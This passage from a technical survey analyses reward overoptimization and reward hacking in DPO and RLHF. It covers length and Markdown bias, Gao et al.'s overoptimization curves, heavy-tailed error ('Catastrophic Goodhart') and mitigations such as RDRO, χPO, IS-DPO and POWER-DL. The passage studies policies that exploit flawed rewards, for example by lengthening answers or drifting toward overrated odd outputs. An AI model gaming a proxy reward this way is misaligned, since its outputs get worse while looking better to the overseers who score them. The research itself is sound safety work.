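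Ferrara and colleagues saw a similar shift with an implicit reward. When they trained the Qwen model with R-DPO at $\alpha = 0.02$, its answers shrank to 138 tokens, but the share with Markdown rose from 62% under DPO to 70%. Annotators liked both length and Markdown, and R-DPO penalized only length.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that it is impossible to tell from scores on a fixed test set whether a correction removed a bias, replaced it with another or went too far, even if the true reward of every test answer is known. Telling these outcomes apart requires sampling from the trained policy and measuring other features as well. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to establish success. Answers can get shorter and the length-controlled win rate can rise even if the correction has introduced a new bias that the judge shares.

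Rafailov and colleagues' test of R-DPO, which adds a length penalty to DPO, supports the view that exploiting length is only one form of reward hacking. On Pythia-2.8B, the penalty changed the relationship between KL divergence and win rate, but quality still fell at high divergence, possibly more than it did without the penalty. At low divergence, R-DPO did worse than ordinary DPO.

### The part of verbosity that density ratios predict

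The theory's clearest prediction is that DPO turns a small preference for length into a much larger change in the policy, roughly in proportion to $1/\beta$. Answers can become much longer than those in the data even if the estimated reward is accurate. Park and colleagues' results match this prediction in direction and in dependence on $\beta$. But the prediction comes from the optimal policy of the RLHF objective, so an explicit reward model with the same preference for length would lead to the same lengthening.

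The theory doesn't predict that DPO will favour length when the labels are neutral. Summing the log ratios of the tokens gives the exact log ratio of the answer, and any bias this sum causes depends on how a network learns from limited data. The theory also doesn't explain why length grew so much more than Markdown when annotators liked both equally. Poor coverage leaves the rewards of very long answers undetermined, but they could be too low as easily as too high. If networks tend to learn simple features first, that would help explain why length is so often the feature that changes, but the density-ratio theory doesn't predict this tendency.

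A better test would vary the length preference in the labels and compare DPO with RLHF at the same $\beta$. It could use Fisch and colleagues' summarization datasets, in which the longer summary wins between 20% and 80% of the time. If annotator preference is the main cause of longer answers, both methods should lengthen answers when longer summaries usually win, shorten them when they usually lose, and leave length about the same when wins are evenly split. If DPO still lengthened answers on the evenly split data and RLHF did not, the implicit reward would have to be the cause.

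## Does the theory predict quality that rises and then falls?

Researchers measured overoptimization, in which quality rises and then falls, with explicit reward models before anyone looked for it in DPO, so a cause that applies only to implicit rewards can't be the whole explanation.

### The curve for explicit reward models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the better one. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels, then optimized a policy against each proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

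They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they fitted the gold scores with

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The coefficients differ between the two formulas. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the $\beta$ in DPO and measures how quickly further optimization turns from a gain into a loss. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at 20 nats and returns to its starting level at 148 nats. For any positive $\beta$, the number of nats at the return point is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the number at the peak. For best-of-n, it is four times.

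Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying different forms rather than deriving them. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. But the best-of-n formula, which they chose using data up to about 6 nats, correctly predicted the gold scores up to 10 nats.

Larger proxies gave a smaller $\beta$, so quality declined later and more slowly. More labels also helped, though less regularly, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Policy size made little difference, as policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence. Like early stopping, a KL penalty limited how far the policy moved but didn't improve the gold score at a given KL divergence.

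### The same shape without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues tested whether quality rises and then falls in direct alignment algorithms. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of DPO's $\beta$ or its equivalent. They measured quality by win rate instead of a gold score. The win rate is the share of 256 held-out posts for which GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's summary to the dataset's. Because the sample is only 256 posts, each win rate has a standard error of about three percentage points.

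For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. It also rose and then fell within single training runs. The win rates of 6.9B models with a small $\beta$, and so a wide KL budget, peaked after about a quarter of an epoch, then fell while KL divergence kept growing. Gemma2-2b showed similar trends when trained with DPO and SLiC on Anthropic's dialogues.

IPO kept policies closer to the reference and reduced the decline in quality, with little or no decline at 6.9B. The 1B models moved furthest from the reference, performed worst and began to decline almost immediately.

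Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, which is essentially their best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The data therefore support a curve that bends in $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, but not a particular equation.

Rafailov and colleagues also checked whether the implicit reward could be used to detect the decline. For DPO and SLiC, its accuracy at ranking chosen answers above rejected ones had little or no relationship with the win rate. IPO showed a weak relationship, but only because larger models were better at both. The training loss was no more informative, so a developer who used either measure to choose a checkpoint could easily pick one past the peak.

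### Likelihood, entropy and newer models

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, plotted quality against the likelihood of the chosen answers instead of KL divergence. They trained Cohere's 7- and 35-billion-parameter Command R models using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss. They then used a closed-source reward model to compare the trained models' answers with those of other chatbots on 433 prompts.

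The best models gave the chosen answers a moderate likelihood. Models that gave them a higher likelihood tended to recall facts better, while those that gave them a lower likelihood tended to produce more varied answers. Widening the likelihood gap between chosen and rejected answers improved quality only up to a point. With DPO and IPO, very large gaps could reduce quality after 1,000 steps, about half an epoch on UltraFeedback. Likelihood had no significant correlation with answer length, so verbosity is unlikely to explain the pattern.

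Shi and colleagues propose two warning signs, both based on the ten most probable next tokens:

- **Entropy starts to fall.** At first, DPO and IPO make the preferred tokens less dominant, so the distribution over the top ten becomes more even. Later, other tokens overtake the preferred ones and the distribution becomes concentrated again. This reversal often coincided with the peak in quality.
- **The top ten tokens lose probability as a group.** This happened with the hinge loss. The model then samples more unlikely tokens, and may switch languages in the middle of an answer.

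A developer can monitor both during training without a judge. But they need testing on other model families and against human judgments, since a policy can also exploit the reward model used as the judge here.

Evidence from newer models is more scattered but also suggests that quality rises and then falls. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, worked with models of 7 to 34 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B, and report that DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose for the first few epochs and then dropped. The peak came much later than the quarter of an epoch seen in the Pythia experiments, so that timing isn't a general rule.

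Mathematics gives a cleaner measure of quality, because each answer is right or wrong. In *Harnessing Negative Signals* (2025), DPO runs on reasoning data with $\beta$ at 0.01 and 0.1 stayed stable throughout training. Their accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 80.3% and 78.3%, below the run with $\beta = 0.001$. The learning rate was ten times lower for each tenfold increase in $\beta$, which probably contributed to the difference. With a better learning rate, $\beta = 0.01$ reached 81.2%.

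The most extreme case comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which applied DPO to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. In one scenario at $\beta = 0.05$, the model counted upward or repeated itself endlessly at the end of its answers. Avoiding this required raising $\beta$ to 0.2. The 8B model didn't need this change, so a larger model isn't always safer.

### Which findings the theory predicted

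The table compares these findings with the theory of density-ratio estimation. "Predicted" means the theory implies the result. "Fits" means the theory is consistent with both the result and its opposite.

| Finding | Relevant theory | Status |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence keeps growing during training, and grows more at small β | Separable labels push the ratio toward infinity, and a small β slows this less | Predicted |
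| IPO moves less far and declines less | IPO gives each pair a finite target | Predicted |
| Implicit reward accuracy is a poor guide to quality | Accuracy depends only on the ranking of answers in the data | Predicted |
| Quality falls at large KL divergence | Probability can move to answers the data never compare | Fits |
| Larger models decline less | More capacity reduces misspecification but makes labels easier to separate | Fits |
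| The time of the peak and the exact curve | None | Open |

The prediction about IPO is the strongest, because Azar and colleagues made it before these experiments. It covers only part of the problem, because a finite target for each pair still leaves unseen answers unconstrained. The quality of IPO-trained models also fell in some of the experiments.

The prediction about accuracy follows from how the policy uses the reward. Multiplying every implicit reward by ten leaves the accuracy unchanged but raises every density ratio to the tenth power. Accuracy is also measured only on the test pairs, while most of the policy's probability may be on other answers.

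Separable labels explain why the policy keeps moving, but not why its answers get worse. If the fitted ranking is correct, larger ratios only make the policy choose the better answer more consistently. The timing in the Pythia experiments doesn't fit this explanation either. After a quarter of an epoch, the model had seen about 23,000 pairs once each, so it couldn't yet have gained anything from memorizing a label. In Barla and colleagues' experiments the decline came after several epochs, so memorization could have contributed there.

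Poor coverage is a better explanation for the decline, because the loss does not determine how much probability unseen answers receive. Suppose the reference policy gives 90% of its probability to ordinary answers with a reward of 0, 10% to good answers with a reward of 1, and 0.01% to odd answers that nobody has compared. The odd answers have a true reward of −1, but the model estimates it as 2. The next table shows the optimal policy for the estimated rewards at different values of DPO's $\beta$.

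| β | KL divergence (nats) | Share of odd answers | Average estimated reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.01% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.06% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.3% | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 1.7 | 4.5% | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| 0.125 | 6.9 | 75% | 1.75 | −0.50 |
| 0.1 | 8.7 | 96% | 1.96 | −0.91 |

True quality rises while the policy is mainly replacing ordinary answers with good ones, then collapses when odd answers become dominant. If the model had estimated the odd answers' reward as −2, quality would have risen toward 1 and stayed there. Poor coverage can produce either error, but when there are many kinds of unseen answer, a policy that follows the estimates will move toward those whose reward is overestimated. The 70B model's counting sequences may be an example, since the preference data probably contained none.

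The effect of model size is hard to interpret. Rafailov and colleagues used the same learning rate for all three sizes, but Mahadik and Golebiowski (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, found that DPO's best learning rate changes with model size, so poor tuning could account for some of the 1B model's trouble. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) summarizes wider evidence that larger explicit reward models lead to better results, but that more capable agents often exploit a misspecified reward more. In DPO the policy and the reward model are the same network, so making it larger could have both effects.

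### How much of the curve has a derivation

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived part of the curve from a simple model of choosing among answers. The answers' true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. There are $M$ comparisons, the policy may move at most $K$ nats from its starting point, and a fraction $p$ of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. The gain in true reward is then at most

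$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The two terms inside the minimum have separate causes:

1. A budget of $K$ nats is roughly enough to pick the best of $e^K$ random answers. The best of that many normal draws is about $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ above average, which explains why quality first rises with $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$.
2. The labels carry no information about answers that nobody compared. At most $2M$ answers appear in the comparisons, and on average at most $2pM$ of them are relevant to the prompt. Choosing the best of these gives the second limit.

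With 300,000 comparisons and $p = 0.001$, the gain can't exceed 3.6 standard deviations, and moving more than 6.4 nats doesn't raise the limit. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it only to 4.2.

Aouad and colleagues tested the second limit with a 70B gold model and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They increased the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that reward and a line in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, which is too close to tell which fits better. The square root fit better for the larger proxies.

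The bound holds for any method that learns from the comparisons, including DPO, as long as the answers are independent. Even with $p = 1$, the 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries would support a useful distance of only about 12 nats. Song and colleagues' DPO policies, also trained to summarize Reddit posts, moved about four to six times as far. Real answers share features, so a policy can learn about one answer from another, and the true limit may be higher. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, and DPO may too.

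This derivation predicts that quality rises and then levels off, but not that it falls. In one of the proofs, the estimated reward of each answer is its expected true reward given the labels. The average estimated reward and the average true reward are then equal for every policy, so optimizing the estimate harder can't reduce expected quality. Too few labels therefore produce a plateau if the estimates account properly for uncertainty. For quality to fall, the model has to overrate answers it has little data on, as in the example with the odd answers. Barla and colleagues point out that neither DPO nor ordinary RLHF corrects for this, because both treat the fitted reward as exact.

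### Does every imperfect reward fail under pressure?

A rival account explains the rise and fall without density ratios. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues call overoptimization a structural guarantee when a policy optimizes a compressed version of human values, and they point to the same pattern in RLHF, DPO and best-of-n sampling. The experiments with gold reward models support this account to the extent that they show the rise and fall without any implicit reward.

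But an imperfect reward isn't enough to make quality fall. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Gao and colleagues show that a gain of 2 in the proxy then brings an expected gain of 1 in the true reward, so the expected true reward keeps rising with more optimization. They conclude that the decline must have another cause, and suspect that the proxies fail on answers unlike their training data.

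Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the outcome also depends on how often very large errors occur. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. Suppose that probability is $1/t^3$, so that one answer in a million from the reference policy has an error above 100. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time raises its average proxy reward by about 1 or more, with a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats. A policy that gives answers with errors above 10,000 once in 10,000 times achieves the same increase with a KL divergence of only 0.002 nats. If the error were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same increase would require at least 0.5 nats.

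With heavy-tailed error, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying almost identical to the reference policy, and its true quality need not improve. A KL penalty can't prevent this. But if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit.

Kwa and colleagues then examined the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Producing the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have added 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

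If the errors are light-tailed, the theorem seems to rule out the decline that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues prefer to explain the decline by a dependence between error and quality, since the features that earn undeserved reward may also make answers worse. The odd answers in the earlier example have this property. Wang and colleagues' survey cites work in which retraining the reward model on new feedback slowed overoptimization, though with diminishing gains. One would expect this if many of the harmful errors lie outside the original data.

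The definition of implicit rewards rules out a heavy upper tail under the reference policy. This is an inference from the definition, not a published result. If an answer's implicit reward is above $t$, its probability under the reference policy is less than $e^{-t/\beta}$ times its probability under the trained policy, where $\beta$ is again DPO's. The trained policy's probabilities sum to one, so all such answers together have a reference probability below $e^{-t/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.1$, answers with an implicit reward above 1 make up less than 0.005% of the reference policy's answers.

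If true rewards are bounded, a DPO policy therefore can't often write answers that it heavily overrates while its KL divergence from the reference policy stays negligible. It can still put nearly all its probability on overrated answers, but at $\beta = 0.1$ a policy that mostly writes answers with an implicit reward above 1 must be about 10 nats or more from the reference. An explicit reward model has no built-in link between a high score and distance from the reference policy.

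## What happens when the ratio is bounded or reweighted

If poor ratio estimates cause reward hacking, methods that estimate or use the ratio better should reduce it. Testing this requires measuring true quality as the policy moves away from the reference. A higher final benchmark score is weaker evidence, because many changes to a training method can raise it.

| Method | What it changes | What the experiments measured |
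|---|---|---|
| Relative density ratio optimization (RDRO) | Estimates a ratio that has an upper limit | Final benchmark scores and drift from the reference |
| Chi-squared preference optimization (χPO) | Penalizes large ratios more heavily than KL divergence does | Quality over the course of training |
| Importance-weighted DPO (IS-DPO) | Weights each pair by how likely the current policy is to write it | Quality against KL divergence |
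| POWER-DL | Reduces the influence of unreliable labels | Final benchmark scores |
| f-HAL | Adds preference data to reinforcement learning | Final safety and ability scores |

### Relative density ratios

An ordinary density ratio $p/q$ has no upper limit, because $q$ can be arbitrarily small. The relative density ratio puts a mixture in the denominator:

$$\frac{p}{\alpha p + (1-\alpha)q}$$

The denominator is at least $\alpha p$, so the relative ratio can't exceed $1/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1/2$, the bound is 2, and ordinary ratios of a thousand and a million become 1.998 and 1.999998, so large ratios are harder to tell apart.

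RDRO uses the distribution of preferred answers, $p^+$, as $p$ and that of non-preferred answers, $p^-$, as $q$. Like Higuchi and Suzuki's DDRO, which fits $p^-/p^+$, it assumes that the reference policy is a mixture of the two, with a share $\alpha$ of preferred answers. The denominator is then $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the model's version of the ratio is $z = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. With $T = \log z$, the logistic loss is

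$$(1+\alpha)\log(1+e^{T}) - T \quad\text{(preferred)}, \qquad (1-\alpha)\log(1+e^{T}) \quad\text{(non-preferred)}$$

The gradient of each loss is the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta$ multiplied by a coefficient:

$$c^+ = (1+\alpha)\,\sigma(T) - 1, \qquad c^- = (1-\alpha)\,\sigma(T)$$

A negative coefficient means a training step raises the answer's probability. For a preferred answer, the coefficient is zero at a ratio of $1/\alpha$ and positive above it. Both coefficients lie between −1 and 1, so no answer can dominate a batch through its coefficient alone.

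DDRO's original loss has no such limit. At $\alpha = 1/2$, its coefficients are −1 for preferred answers and $z/(2-z)$ for non-preferred ones. The table gives the resulting push on an answer's log-probability, where positive values mean upward.

| Ratio $z$ | Preferred, DDRO | Preferred, RDRO | Non-preferred, DDRO | Non-preferred, RDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1 | +0.50 | −0.33 | −0.17 |
| 1 | +1 | +0.25 | −1 | −0.25 |
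| 1.9 | +1 | +0.02 | −19 | −0.33 |
| 1.99 | +1 | +0.002 | −199 | −0.33 |

Higuchi and Suzuki observed gradient spikes in training and wrapped each term of the DDRO loss in a log-sigmoid to suppress them. This change removes the guarantee that the policy converges to $p^+$. At $\alpha = 1/2$, it also makes the push on a preferred answer equal to $z/(z+2)$, which grows as the ratio rises. DDRO's KL penalty doesn't counteract this, because the implementation leaves it out of the gradient calculation. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* compares DDRO with RDRO on Llama 3 8B. DDRO moved the log ratios of both preferred and dispreferred answers a long way, while RDRO moved them less and still widened the gap between them.

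At $\alpha = 1/2$, RDRO's loss matches the pairwise NCA loss at $\beta = 1$ term for term, so preference training had already used this bounded ratio under another name.

The bound keeps the ideal policy very close to the reference. If no log ratio exceeds $\ln(1/\alpha)$, the KL divergence can't exceed it either. At $\alpha = 1/2$ this limit is 0.69 nats, compared with tens of nats for Song and colleagues' DPO policies. But the loss enforces the bound on the log ratio only for preferred answers in the data, so an unseen answer's log ratio can still exceed it. The loss on a non-preferred answer also keeps falling as the answer's probability goes to zero, so that answer's log ratio can still fall without limit.

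### The smallest probability of a preferred answer

The error bounds for RDRO and DDRO have the same form. Each limits the squared difference between $\pi_\theta$ and $p^+$, averaged over preferred answers, to a coefficient times the sum of two terms: the lowest loss the model could reach, and a sampling error that shrinks as the dataset grows. The coefficients are

$$\text{RDRO: } \frac{2}{\alpha\mu}, \qquad \text{DDRO: } \frac{2(1-\alpha)^2}{\alpha^2 m_+^2\,\mu}$$

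Here $\mu$ measures the curvature of the convex function that defines the loss, and $m_+$ is the smallest probability that $p^+$ gives to any answer it can produce. A preferred answer of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has probability $0.5^{100}$, or about $8\times10^{-31}$. Since $m_+$ can't be larger than this, $1/m_+^2$ is at least $1.6\times10^{60}$. At $\alpha = 1/2$, the coefficients are $4/\mu$ for RDRO and at least $3\times10^{60}/\mu$ for DDRO.

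RDRO avoids the factor because its ratio has the policy in the numerator. Multiplying an error in the ratio by $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is at most 1, gives the error in probability. The average error over preferred answers is at most $1/\alpha$ times the average error over the reference policy's answers. DDRO's ratio has the policy in the denominator, and its published bound includes a factor of $1/m_+^2$ from converting ratio error to probability error.

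That factor seems to come from a loose step in the bound, not from DDRO itself. Writing $g_\theta$ for DDRO's fitted ratio and $g$ for the true one, its definition gives

$$p^+ - \pi_\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\frac{\pi_\theta\,p^+}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,(g_\theta - g)$$

Since $p^+/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is at most $1/\alpha$ and $\pi_\theta$ is at most 1, the error in probability is at most $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ times the error in the ratio, a bound that doesn't involve $m_+$. This is an inference from the formulas, not a published correction. DDRO's sampling error would still depend on the largest value of $p^-/p^+$, which can be infinite, so RDRO keeps an advantage.

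Neither bound is very informative about long answers. If the policy and $p^+$ both assign an answer a probability near $10^{-30}$, the squared difference is around $10^{-60}$, even if one probability is ten times the other.

### RDRO's benchmark results

The experiments used Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 chat models and two sets of labelled answers derived mostly from UltraFeedback. In UF-G, each prompt has either a preferred or a non-preferred answer, but not both. In MIX-14K, each prompt has one of each, so DPO can train on the same answers in pairs. The scores are length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates after one epoch, averaged over three runs.

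| Model | UF-G, DDRO | UF-G, RDRO | MIX-14K, DDRO | MIX-14K, RDRO | MIX-14K, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 5.4% | 5.6% | 5.2% | 5.3% | 7.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 7.9% | 8.9% | 8.5% | 8.8% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3 3B | 12.1% | 12.6% | 12.5% | 12.7% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.7% | 17.3% | 17.3% | 17.1% | 16.0% |

RDRO did significantly better than DDRO, in the statistical sense, for both Llama models on UF-G, and the two methods were about equal on MIX-14K. The largest difference was on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, where the 8B Llama model scored 70.1% after RDRO on UF-G and 61.5% after DDRO. DPO did much better than RDRO on the Qwen models and worse on the Llama models, so a bounded ratio isn't consistently better. None of these experiments tracked quality as the policy moved further from the reference model, so they don't show whether RDRO reduces overoptimization.

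### A heavier penalty on large ratios

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL divergence is too weak a penalty because it grows only with the logarithm of the ratio. Their method, χPO, adds the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the ratio itself:

$$\chi^2 = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(z-1)^2\big] = \tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[z] - 1\big), \qquad z = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

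Repeating DPO's derivation with both penalties changes the implicit reward from $\beta\log z$ to

$$\beta\,(z + \log z)$$

The rest of the loss is the same as DPO's, except that χPO also clips the reward gap. The KL penalty has to stay because, with the chi-squared penalty alone, some answers can have a probability of exactly zero, and the derivation then fails.

The next table shows, for $\beta = 0.1$, how large an answer's ratio must be for its implicit reward to exceed that of an answer whose probability hasn't changed.

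| Reward gap | Ratio under DPO | Ratio under χPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 148 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 22,000 | 8.8 |
| 2 | 490 million | 18 |

For answers with lower rewards, the logarithm dominates and the two methods behave similarly. A reward gap of −1 divides an answer's probability by about 22,000 under DPO and 8,000 under χPO. A χPO policy can still almost eliminate bad answers, but it can't raise a rare answer's probability very far.

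The chi-squared divergence also has a statistical justification. If the reward estimate has a root-mean-square error of $\varepsilon$ on the reference policy's answers, its average error on another policy's answers is at most about $\varepsilon\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$. The penalty is therefore largest for policies whose estimated reward could be furthest from the truth. Reinforcement learning researchers call this pessimism, because the policy avoids answers when the data can't rule out that they are bad.

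This leads to a guarantee that requires coverage of only one good policy. Let $\pi^*$ be any policy to compare with, and let $C$ be the average of $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over the answers $\pi^*$ produces. With the right $\beta$ and $n$ pairs, χPO's expected reward falls short of that of $\pi^*$ by at most a constant multiple of

$$V e^{2R}\,\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability $1-\delta$. Rewards lie between 0 and $R$, implicit reward gaps can't exceed $V$, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model can represent. Song and colleagues' guarantee for DPO needs coverage of every policy that training could produce.

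The number of pairs needed can still be very large. $C$ is at least the exponential of the KL divergence of $\pi^*$ from the reference, so for a policy 20 nats away it is at least 485 million. The best $\beta$ also depends on $C$, which developers don't know. The proof assumes that the pairs come from the reference policy, that labels follow Bradley–Terry, and that the limit $V$ holds for all answers, but the clipping in the loss enforces a limit only on training pairs. For preferences that don't follow any reward function, Huang and colleagues prove that data covering only one good policy isn't enough for any algorithm.

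Their main example has four answers. With $n = 1{,}000$, the reference policy gives a decent answer 50% of the time, a useless one 49.9%, and each of two rare answers 0.05%. The decent answer has a reward of 0.5 and the useless one 0. One rare answer has a reward of 1 and the other 0, and the model only has to learn from the data which is which. In about 14% of datasets with 1,000 pairs, neither rare answer appears, so the model can do no better than chance at telling them apart. The table gives the average true reward at $\beta = 0.05$.

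| Policy | Model guesses wrong | Model guesses right |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| DPO | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| χPO | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In this example, if the model favours a rare answer, DPO gives that answer 96% of the time and χPO gives it 0.5% of the time. χPO therefore does much worse than DPO when the model's guess is right. Adding an ordinary fine-tuning term to DPO doesn't solve the problem here.

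In the experiment, Huang and colleagues trained Pythia-1B to summarize Reddit posts, with GPT-4o as the judge and three runs per setting.

| β | Epochs | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At $\beta = 0.005$, DPO's policy became almost useless while χPO's stayed usable, a difference far too large to be chance. This is direct evidence about overoptimization. χPO also kept the policy closer to the reference in KL divergence at the same $\beta$, as its heavier penalty should. But its best result was barely better than DPO's, and after four epochs at $\beta = 0.05$ its quality fell too. The penalty made the choice of $\beta$ and stopping time less critical, but did not clearly raise the best achievable quality.

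### Weighting pairs by the current policy

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, start from the mismatch between the fixed training pairs and the answers the policy now writes. Early in training, DPO's loss contains an approximate KL penalty, a term in the squared log-ratio gap. It matches the real penalty only if the pairs come from the current policy. Their method, IS-DPO, therefore multiplies each pair's loss by an importance weight:

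$$w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

If the original pairs come from the reference policy and the two policies can produce the same answers, the weighted loss has the same expected value as the loss on new pairs from the current policy. But the weights vary enormously. By the exp(KL) rule, a policy 30 nats from the reference would need about $10^{13}$ samples when weighting single answers, and pairs would need more because each contains two answers. IS-DPO limits the variance by capping the weight, which introduces bias. The best cap was $e^1$, or about 2.7. The published formula takes the maximum of the weight and the cap, but capping the weight as described requires the minimum.

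Because the cap is so low, IS-DPO can't closely approximate training on new pairs once the policy has moved far. Shrinking weights more plausibly explain its results. DPO often lowers the probability of both answers. If the chosen answer has lost 2 nats and the rejected one 8, the weight is $e^{-10}$, or about 0.00005, and the pair has almost no further influence. At $\beta = 0.1$, ordinary DPO would still give that pair 35% of the maximum weight. Nguyen and colleagues found that the average ratio of policy to reference fell during training, and they compare the effect to early stopping. Shrinking weights remove much of the pressure that moves probability toward unseen answers, but they don't correct the estimated reward of those answers.

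The IS-DPO experiments used Reddit summaries and Llama-3.2-3B, with a gold reward model both to label the pairs and to judge the results. At $\beta = 0.01$, DPO peaked after 30 to 40% of the data and then declined as KL divergence grew, as did DPO with a fine-tuning term and DPO with a length penalty. IS-DPO improved or held steady over two epochs, and its KL divergence stopped growing at about 30 nats. χPO also avoided the decline. At $\beta = 0.1$, IS-DPO moved further from the reference than the other methods and reached a higher win rate, so staying close to the reference doesn't fully explain its advantage.

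On Anthropic's dialogues at $\beta = 0.05$, GPT-4 preferred IS-DPO's answers to the dataset's chosen ones 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO and 67.2% for χPO. The ranking of methods depends on the judge, since a learned reward model rated length-penalized DPO above ordinary DPO, 83.9% to 81.8%, while GPT-4 preferred the length-penalized version's answers only 58.0% of the time.

### Labels on poorly covered answers

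Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, object that Huang and colleagues' four-answer example depends on a model changing its estimate for an answer that never appears in the data. They show that one unlucky label can do similar damage, and they distinguish two cases:

- In Type I reward hacking, a bad answer with few comparisons wins by chance, and the policy learns to give it.
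- In Type II, a good answer with few comparisons loses by chance, and the policy stops giving it, even if the starting model already gave it often.

Each case uses a problem with three answers and rewards between 0 and 1. The trained policy has at least a 10% chance of falling short of the best available one by more than 0.15 in the first problem and 0.1 in the second. The first result applies to DPO, IPO and SimPO at any setting, and to χPO for $\beta$ up to 1/3. This doesn't contradict χPO's guarantee, because the pairs in these problems don't come from the reference policy. Developers often train on other models' answers, so the guarantee often doesn't apply in practice. The examples also show that staying close to the starting model isn't the same as staying close to the data.

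POWER-DL has one remedy for each type. POWER, the first part, replaces the penalty on divergence from the starting model with a weighted entropy,

$$-\sum_y w(y)\,\pi(y)\log\pi(y)$$

and chooses the policy against an unfavourable estimate of the reward. Its guarantee compares the result with the best policy that the data cover, even if that policy is far from the starting model. The second part, dynamic labels, gradually changes the preference labels during training. With a logistic loss, a pair's gradient is proportional to the difference between its label and the model's predicted preference, so moving an unreliable label toward the prediction reduces its effect.

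Across four combinations of model and dataset, POWER-DL beat DPO by 4.5 to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and by 3.1 to 11.5 on Arena-Hard. Accuracy on GSM8K arithmetic changed from the starting model by −0.6 to +7.1 points with POWER-DL and by −4.6 to +5.5 with DPO. These benchmark gains don't show that chance labels misled the policy less. A direct test would plant wrong labels on rare answers and count how often each trained policy gives those answers.

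### Preference data as an anchor for reinforcement learning

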